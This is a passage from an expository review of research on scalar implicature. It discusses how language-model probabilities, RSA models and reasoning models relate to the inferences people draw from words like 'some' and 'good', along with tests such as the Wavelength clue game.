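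Entropy predicted inference rates, but surprisal did not. People drew the inference more often when T5's completions were less varied. The pattern held when the researchers grouped the completions by meaning. For "The salary is adequate, but not", one group included "good", "great" and "generous", as an employee might see it, and another included "extravagant", as an employer might. A listener who is unsure which scale the speaker has in mind has less reason to rule out any particular word.

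The entropy result is probably less certain than it looks. Its t statistic is −3.28, which would give a p-value of about 0.003 with 32 independent scales. The reported value is 0.001, so the regression seems to have counted each scale more than once.

The two papers don't contradict each other. Both found that surprisal fails to predict van Tiel and colleagues' data, whether they measured it for words or for meanings. The 2023 paper did not test entropy, and the 2022 paper did not use the other three datasets, so these results don't show whether entropy would predict those too. Entropy and word surprisal can also make different predictions for good reason. If a model gives "huge" nearly all the probability, entropy is low, but the surprisal of "enormous" is high. A listener who reasons about concepts would still readily infer "not enormous", as both low entropy and the concept measure would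 predict.

In 2022, Hu and colleagues suggested that surprisal fails on van Tiel and colleagues' dataset because the test question makes it irrelevant. Once an experimenter has asked whether the student is "not brilliant", participants no longer need to think of "brilliant" themselves. But surprisal did predict the answers in the other three datasets, which used the same kind of question. The explanation suggested in the 2023 paper is instead the quality of the data. Van Tiel and colleagues' dataset had the fewest participants (28), the fewest scales and only ten ratings for each sentence.

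The second explanation seems more plausible. With 39 scales, a correlation of −0.17 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.46 to 0.16, which includes the values found in the other datasets. The result is too imprecise to count strongly against the hypothesis.

An experiment by Ronai and Xiang gives another reason to doubt that the test question removes all uncertainty about alternatives. In their dialogues, "It is good" answered either "Is the movie excellent?" or "Is the movie good?" In both cases, participants then saw "excellent" in the test question. The average inference rate was 61% when the dialogue mentioned the stronger word and 35% when it mentioned only the weaker one. It seems to matter whether "excellent" was already part of the conversation when the speaker chose "good".

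The dialogue may have had another effect. Someone who answers "It is good" when asked whether a movie is excellent has avoided saying yes, which in itself hints that the answer is no. Ronai and Xiang point out that answering "It is popular" to "Is the movie good?" would have a similar effect, although "popular" and "good" aren't on the same scale.

Even with the stronger word in the dialogue, the scales still differed and kept much the same order. Ronai and Xiang argue that listeners are separately uncertain about which alternative is relevant and whether to rule it out. Adding "only", as in "The movie is only good", forces listeners to rule out something stronger. When the researchers combined "only" with the question about the stronger word, the differences between scales nearly disappeared. Surprisal and entropy address only the first uncertainty, so they could not explain all of scalar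 diversity even if they measured expectations perfectly.

### How good are the stand-ins?

The argument assumes that a language model's probabilities resemble human expectations. Hu and colleagues checked this with data from Ronai and Xiang, who had asked people to complete a reply to "The movie is good" that began "So you mean it's not". The more surprising a strong scalemate was to GPT-2, the less often people produced it, but the correlation was only −0.36, so surprisal accounted for 13% of the variance. The data also came from the only dataset in which word surprisal predicted inference rates.

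GPT-2 is therefore a rough stand-in for human expectations. But errors in measuring expectations would usually weaken their measured correlation with inferences, so the real relationship may be stronger than it appears. Ronai and Xiang also found that people's own completions predict inference rates, so support for the hypothesis doesn't depend on GPT-2 alone.

I am more cautious about the concept measure. Methods like GloVe often give opposites such as "hot" and "cold" similar representations because they occur in similar contexts. Unrelated words can also add to the sum. In the invented example, "red" contributes 0.004, almost as much as "enormous". With 1,000 adjectives, such contributions could add up, and the measure might partly reflect how likely GPT-2 is to continue with any adjective rather than a phrase like "too big". Controlling for the total probability of adjectives would help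 rule this out.

Beliefs about the world are also a problem, because they can produce the same answers as scalar inference. Hu and colleagues discuss an example from the linguist Daniel Lassiter: if a movie started at 2:30, would you conclude that it did not finish at 2:30? Almost anyone would say yes, because movies take time. The experiments would count that answer as a scalar inference from "start" to "not finish", even though people can give it without considering what else the speaker could have said. In RSA, the prior probability $P(m)$ alone would produce this answer.

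Such beliefs could also create a misleading correlation. Hu and colleagues' frame for this scale is "The runner started, but did not finish". People often write about things that someone started and didn't finish, so a language model may well assign "finish" low surprisal there. What usually happens could then cause both the high inference rates and the low surprisal. The analyses do not control for this, and Hu and colleagues accept that a complete account must include prior beliefs.

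### Later uses of the idea

*Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics and Scalar Diversity* (Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert, 2024) used the two surprisal measures as a baseline for predicting whether at least half of participants would draw an inference. On a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to yes and no cases, the baseline reached 0.71. GPT-4 scored 0.70 when asked the question directly, and Flan-T5-xxl, a smaller Google model, scored 0.82. The researchers trained the baseline on human answers but gave GPT-4 no examples, which gave the baseline an advantage. Still, GPT-4 answered "no" at least 90% of the time, so a model's answers can be a poor guide to inferences that word probabilities help predict. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) found that small models showed graded differences between scales only with some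 combinations of model and prompt.

Hu and colleagues used language models to weigh alternatives from a list. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*, also use them to come up with the alternatives. Their framework, SAGE, divides a pragmatic task into steps. Language models propose and evaluate alternatives, and ordinary code combines the results.

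One of their tests uses sentences like "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die", which suggests that Bart didn't kill the sheriff in the usual way, since the speaker could have said "killed". The program has to choose between a typical and an unusual interpretation. A language model proposes other ways to express each one, and if any of them is simpler than the original sentence, the program rules out that interpretation. It then chooses the most likely one left. Using GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, the program chose correctly about 80% of the time for both plain and roundabout sentences. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 almost always chose the typical interpretation, even for roundabout sentences.

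The models were better at proposing alternatives than at judging them by theoretical standards. People rated the models' sentences about as natural as the researchers' own sentences for the same situations. But the models' judgments of which sentence was simpler depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. In another test, GPT-3.5 was asked which of the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, such as being relevant and brief, a speaker had broken, and it flagged almost all of them, while people were more selective. The models did well at the more intuitive task of judging which of two situations was more typical.

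This gives some support to using language models as a source of alternatives. But listeners may not consider every sentence that would be natural to say, and Tsvilodub and colleagues did not test inference rates across scales. Their results also suggest that researchers should be careful about how they obtain the judgments a theory needs. Tsvilodub and colleagues propose comparing the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, as Hu and colleagues do, instead of prompting it for a judgment.

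## Whether language models have pragmatic competence

GPT-2's probabilities helped Hu and colleagues predict how often people infer "not enormous" from "big", but GPT-2 never had to draw that inference. It would be easy to conclude from such a result that language models understand what speakers mean, but that runs together three different claims:

- A model's probabilities predict which inferences people draw.
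- A model draws those inferences itself, for example by answering that not all the students passed.
- A model draws them by reasoning about the speaker's goals and what else she could have said.

A model could predict people's inferences only because it has learned which words writers tend to contrast. It could also answer "not all" because that phrase often appears near "some", without reasoning about what a speaker means.

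The 2023 study supports only the claim about prediction. Hu and colleagues say their results mainly concern how listeners find alternatives rather than how they rule them out. They consider the results compatible with RSA, but they used language models to test a theory about people rather than to find out how models interpret sentences.

Hu and colleagues also advise researchers who do want to test models to ask whether a model responds to the same factors that make people more or less likely to draw an inference. A benchmark called IMPPRES instead scores models on how often they treat "Jo ate some of the cake" as implying that Jo didn't eat all of it. A model that always drew this kind of inference would get a perfect score on a pass-or-fail test, but it would also conclude "not hideous" from "ugly", which people rarely do.

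### Asking a model or measuring its probabilities

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares the two main ways to find out what a model has learned about language. A researcher can measure the model's probabilities, for instance by checking whether it assigns a higher probability to "The keys are here" than to "The keys is here". Or the researcher can ask the model which sentence is better English, which also requires the model to interpret the question and express what it has learned as an answer.

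Hu and Levy made this comparison for predicting words, choosing between words and judging grammar. They used three kinds of prompt, some closer than others to plain next-word prediction. The direct measurements generally gave better results, and the model's answers agreed with them less as the prompts differed more from next-word prediction. Answers improved when the model could compare two contrasting sentences. Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure on a prompt is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the relevant knowledge. They also point out what researchers lose when a company restricts access to its model's probabilities.

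Their models included Flan-T5, which is now old, and their tasks were not about pragmatics. The advantage they found for direct measurement may not hold for newer models or other tasks.

That result did not hold when Cho compared the two methods on scalar inference in 2026. Cho used three Flan-T5 models and three of Alibaba's Qwen2 models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, and generated 100 sentences for each of Ronai and Xiang's 60 word pairs. In the direct test, Cho checked whether the models gave "The movie is not excellent" a higher probability than "The movie is excellent" after "The movie is good". In the prompts, Cho asked either whether one could conclude a given sentence from "The movie is good" or which of the two sentences one could conclude.

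Direct measurement gave fewer pragmatic answers than prompting in nearly all conditions. Cho notes exceptions among smaller Flan-T5 models and concludes that neither method is consistently better. The two methods agreed poorly on individual items, with correlations between −0.15 and 0.27. One likely reason for the low direct scores is that the sentence with "not" is always a word longer, and each extra word tends to lower a sentence's probability. Tests of grammar usually compare sentences that are much more alike.

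The high scores from prompting are no more convincing. Cho counts the pragmatic answer as correct for every word pair, but the people in Ronai and Xiang's experiment drew the inference less than half the time. When the Qwen2 models had to choose between two sentences, their answers showed virtually no difference between word pairs in eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt, unlike people's answers. Several combinations still scored close to 100%. The models may not have drawn an inference at all, because "The movie is excellent" plainly doesn't follow from "The movie is good", and that is enough to make "not excellent" the better of the two options.

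In *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026), Cho instead examined the lists of numbers that four open models use to represent sentences internally. Cho used the differences between the representations of sentences like "Not all pets prefer to sleep in the sun" and "All pets prefer to sleep in the sun" to compute a direction that separates the two kinds. Adding a multiple of this direction to the representation of the corresponding sentence with "some" moves it towards "not all".

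Without this push, the weaker sentences were rarely closer to the pragmatic reading. An equal push for all 121 word pairs brought most of them closer but erased their original order (correlations were between −0.02 and 0.05). When Cho varied the strength of the push, the correlations with the original order were between 0.27 and 0.39. Cho concludes that the models already encode differences in how strongly each word suggests an inference. But Cho set those differences in advance, giving the strongest pushes to pairs like "some" and "all" and the weakest to pairs like "ugly" and "hideous". The experiment also measured the similarity of representations, not the models' answers, so it is weak evidence that the models draw graded inferences themselves.

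### Reasoning models and the literal reading

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can often control how much. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, tested 40 open models of this kind and seven closed ones, changing only the amount of reasoning. The task was to judge whether a speaker who says "Some boys play" believes that not all boys play.

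One theory is that scalar inferences take people effort, in which case more thinking should produce more of them. Adults are slower to reject "Some elephants are mammals" than to accept it, and they reject it less often under time pressure, though researchers dispute what this shows. Another theory is that people infer "not all" from "some" by default and can then cancel the inference by checking the literal meaning, so more thinking could produce fewer inferences.

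With more reasoning, 30 of the 40 open models interpreted "some", "or", or both words significantly more literally, while four became less literal. (The pragmatic reading of "or" is "not both".) Among the closed models, GPT-5 gave the pragmatic reading of "some" about 21 percentage points less often at high effort than at minimal effort. On a set of 300 "some" sentences, Qwen3-8B gave the pragmatic reading 38.8% of the time with reasoning switched off and 1.1% of the time after full reasoning.

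Kou and colleagues also cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning short at different points and made it answer immediately. The share of "not all" answers rose from 35.8% with no reasoning to 52.0% after 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), then fell to 1.1%. In 67.4% of its reasoning texts, the model gave the pragmatic answer at some early cut but the literal answer at the end. These results show that the model can produce the pragmatic reading and that its finished reasoning usually leads it away from that reading. They don't directly reveal the model's intermediate states, because cutting the text short changes its situation.

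Reasoning improved the same model, Qwen3-8B, at inferences that depend on context, raising its accuracy on one set of indirect answers by 17.5 points. For example, if someone answers "Did you leave fingerprints?" with "I wore gloves", the listener should infer "no". The model's low score on "some" therefore looks more like a bias toward the logical reading than a general inability to go beyond the literal meaning. If a test accepts only one answer, researchers cannot tell whether a model chose the literal reading or failed to see the alternative.

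That preference depends on how developers train a model after its initial training on text. In OLMo-3, training on examples of written reasoning cut pragmatic readings of "some" from 75.6% to 39.7%, even when the model answered without reasoning. But a version of Qwen2.5 trained on written reasoning gave pragmatic readings 85.9% of the time, compared with 41.0% for the original. The preference also depends on the format of the question. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 became about 21 points more pragmatic about "some" on yes-or-no questions, but about 5 points less pragmatic when it had three options. DeepSeek-V4 also became more pragmatic with reasoning on the yes-or-no questions. The shift towards literal readings is common among the models tested, but more reasoning doesn't always cause it.

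### Right answers without the utterance

Some tests are so easy that passing them doesn't show that a model draws inferences. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, collected 271 passages that each imply something and asked models whether the implied statement was true or false. In one, Bo asks whether Aya needs help, and Aya replies, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks." Her reply implies that Bo could help by buying the drinks. The scalar passages came from the same telephone conversations that Degen used.

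| Source of the implication | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| "Some" in telephone conversations | 1.00 | 1.00 (Gemma 3 27B) |
| Newspaper articles | 0.90 | 0.94 (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Invented conversations | 0.91 | 0.81 (GPT-5.4 with reasoning) |
| Other remarks in telephone conversations | 0.78 | 0.60 (Llama 3.3 70B) |

*Share of implications recognised.*

The researchers then asked about the implied statements without showing the passages. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still got every scalar item right. They answered that not all places charge a certain tax without seeing the sentence about "some places", presumably because such statements are usually true. Success on these items is therefore no evidence that a model has drawn an inference from "some", or that it hasn't, since a model could both expect a statement to be true and be able to infer it. Prior beliefs cause the same problem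 in experiments on people, as in Lassiter's example of the movie that started at 2:30.

The remarks from real telephone conversations are a harder test, and every leading model except Llama 3.3 70B scored below chance on them. People probably had an easier standard to meet than the models, though. A model had to give the implied statement a higher probability of being true than false. People rated its likelihood from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted a rating as recognition if it was above that person's own average. Half the passages each person rated included a later remark withdrawing the implication, which lowered that average.

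The study was mainly about those later remarks. Aya might add, "Though they must have gotten around to it by now," which should make Bo less sure that Cai needs help. On the real conversations, Qwen 3 32B with reasoning lowered its probability after such a remark 84% of the time, close to the 92% for people. But it both recognised the original implication and then lowered its probability in only 40% of cases, compared with 72% for people. Much of the difference therefore comes from the model missing the implication in the first place.

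Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also conclude that models are better at keeping beliefs than at changing them. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for keeping its answer after an irrelevant remark, but only 0.32 when a remark should have strengthened or weakened its belief. Part of the gap may come from the method, because they estimated GPT-5.4's probabilities from ten sampled answers. If all ten were already "true", no supporting remark could raise the estimate.

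### The Wavelength game

A cooperative game better shows whether models take the other person into account. In Wavelength, a speaker sees a number from 0 to 100 on a scale between two opposite concepts and gives a clue, which a listener uses to guess the number. For 70 on a scale from "hot" to "cold", one person offered "early winter", and listeners guessed 76 on average. *On the Same Wavelength?* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Levy co-wrote, tested models in both roles.

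The researchers chose 50 pairs of concepts and two numbers for each pair, making 100 problems, and recruited 708 people. For each problem, five participants and the researchers each wrote a clue. Fifteen listeners tried each clue, and the researchers kept the one that led to the most accurate guesses. Another 25 people then guessed from that clue, bringing its total to 40 guesses.

The researchers tested three sizes each of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, plus DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. Each model answered either immediately or after reasoning step by step, and they tested both methods with and without an added RSA calculation.

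Larger models did better as listeners, and the guesses of the best model in each family typically correlated above 0.9 with people's average guesses. Using step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3 32B missed the target by 9.9 points on average, compared with 9.0 for people's average guess. The human figure slightly overstates people's accuracy, because the researchers selected the clues partly using the same people's guesses. The models differed more clearly from people in the spread of their guesses. Forty people gave a wide range of answers, while a model usually concentrated its probability on a few numbers.

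That concentration may explain why RSA did not significantly improve the models' guesses. RSA lowers the probability of a number that other clues would convey well. Suppose a model divides its probability between 75 and 70, and the possible clues point to 75 three times as strongly as to 70. RSA would reduce a starting probability of 60% on 75 to 33%, changing the best guess to 70, but would reduce 98% only to 94%. Qiu and colleagues also tried giving models alternative clues from stronger or weaker models, which made little difference, so poor alternatives are probably not the cause.

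Another possible explanation is that the models already reason about alternatives. Qiu and colleagues found signs of this in many of the reasoning texts, but the listener's text they print is not a strong example. Given "soup" on a scale from "snack" to "meal", Qwen3 32B discusses how filling soup is and mentions other snacks, but it does not discuss why the speaker chose "soup" over another clue. Much of the game may need only knowledge of soup or winter, so a model that guesses well can interpret an open-ended clue but may not have reasoned about the speaker.

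RSA helped much more when the models wrote the clues. The program took 32 candidate clues from the model and favoured those that would lead the model, acting as a listener, to the right number. When the number was 60 on a scale from "short" to "long", Qwen3 32B's immediate answer was "jeans", and people guessed 84. With RSA it chose "novella", and they guessed 49.

| Who guessed | Immediate clue | Immediate, with RSA | Clue after reasoning | After reasoning, with RSA | Human clue |
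|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 14.4 | 7.7 | 12.3 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 15.2 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| People | 15.5 | 11.9 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 9.0 |

*Average distance from the target, where lower is better. Qwen3 32B wrote all the model clues.*

Qwen3's RSA clues beat the human clues when Qwen3 was the listener, but the human clues were still the best when people were the listeners. The program had selected clues that suited Qwen3, and they lost some of that advantage when someone else had to guess. The human clues also had an advantage, because each had already been the best of six tested on human listeners, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary person's first clue would beat the model's.

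Qiu and colleagues suggest a middle position, in which a model can learn much of pragmatics from text but explicit reasoning about alternatives still helps in many cases. The results with clues support this. Qwen3 could estimate how a listener would interpret a clue well enough to improve its own choices, even for human listeners. But it made full use of that ability only when a separate program compared the candidates. This suggests that in 2025 models of this size did not reliably choose words based on how a listener would interpret them, even when they could predict the interpretation.
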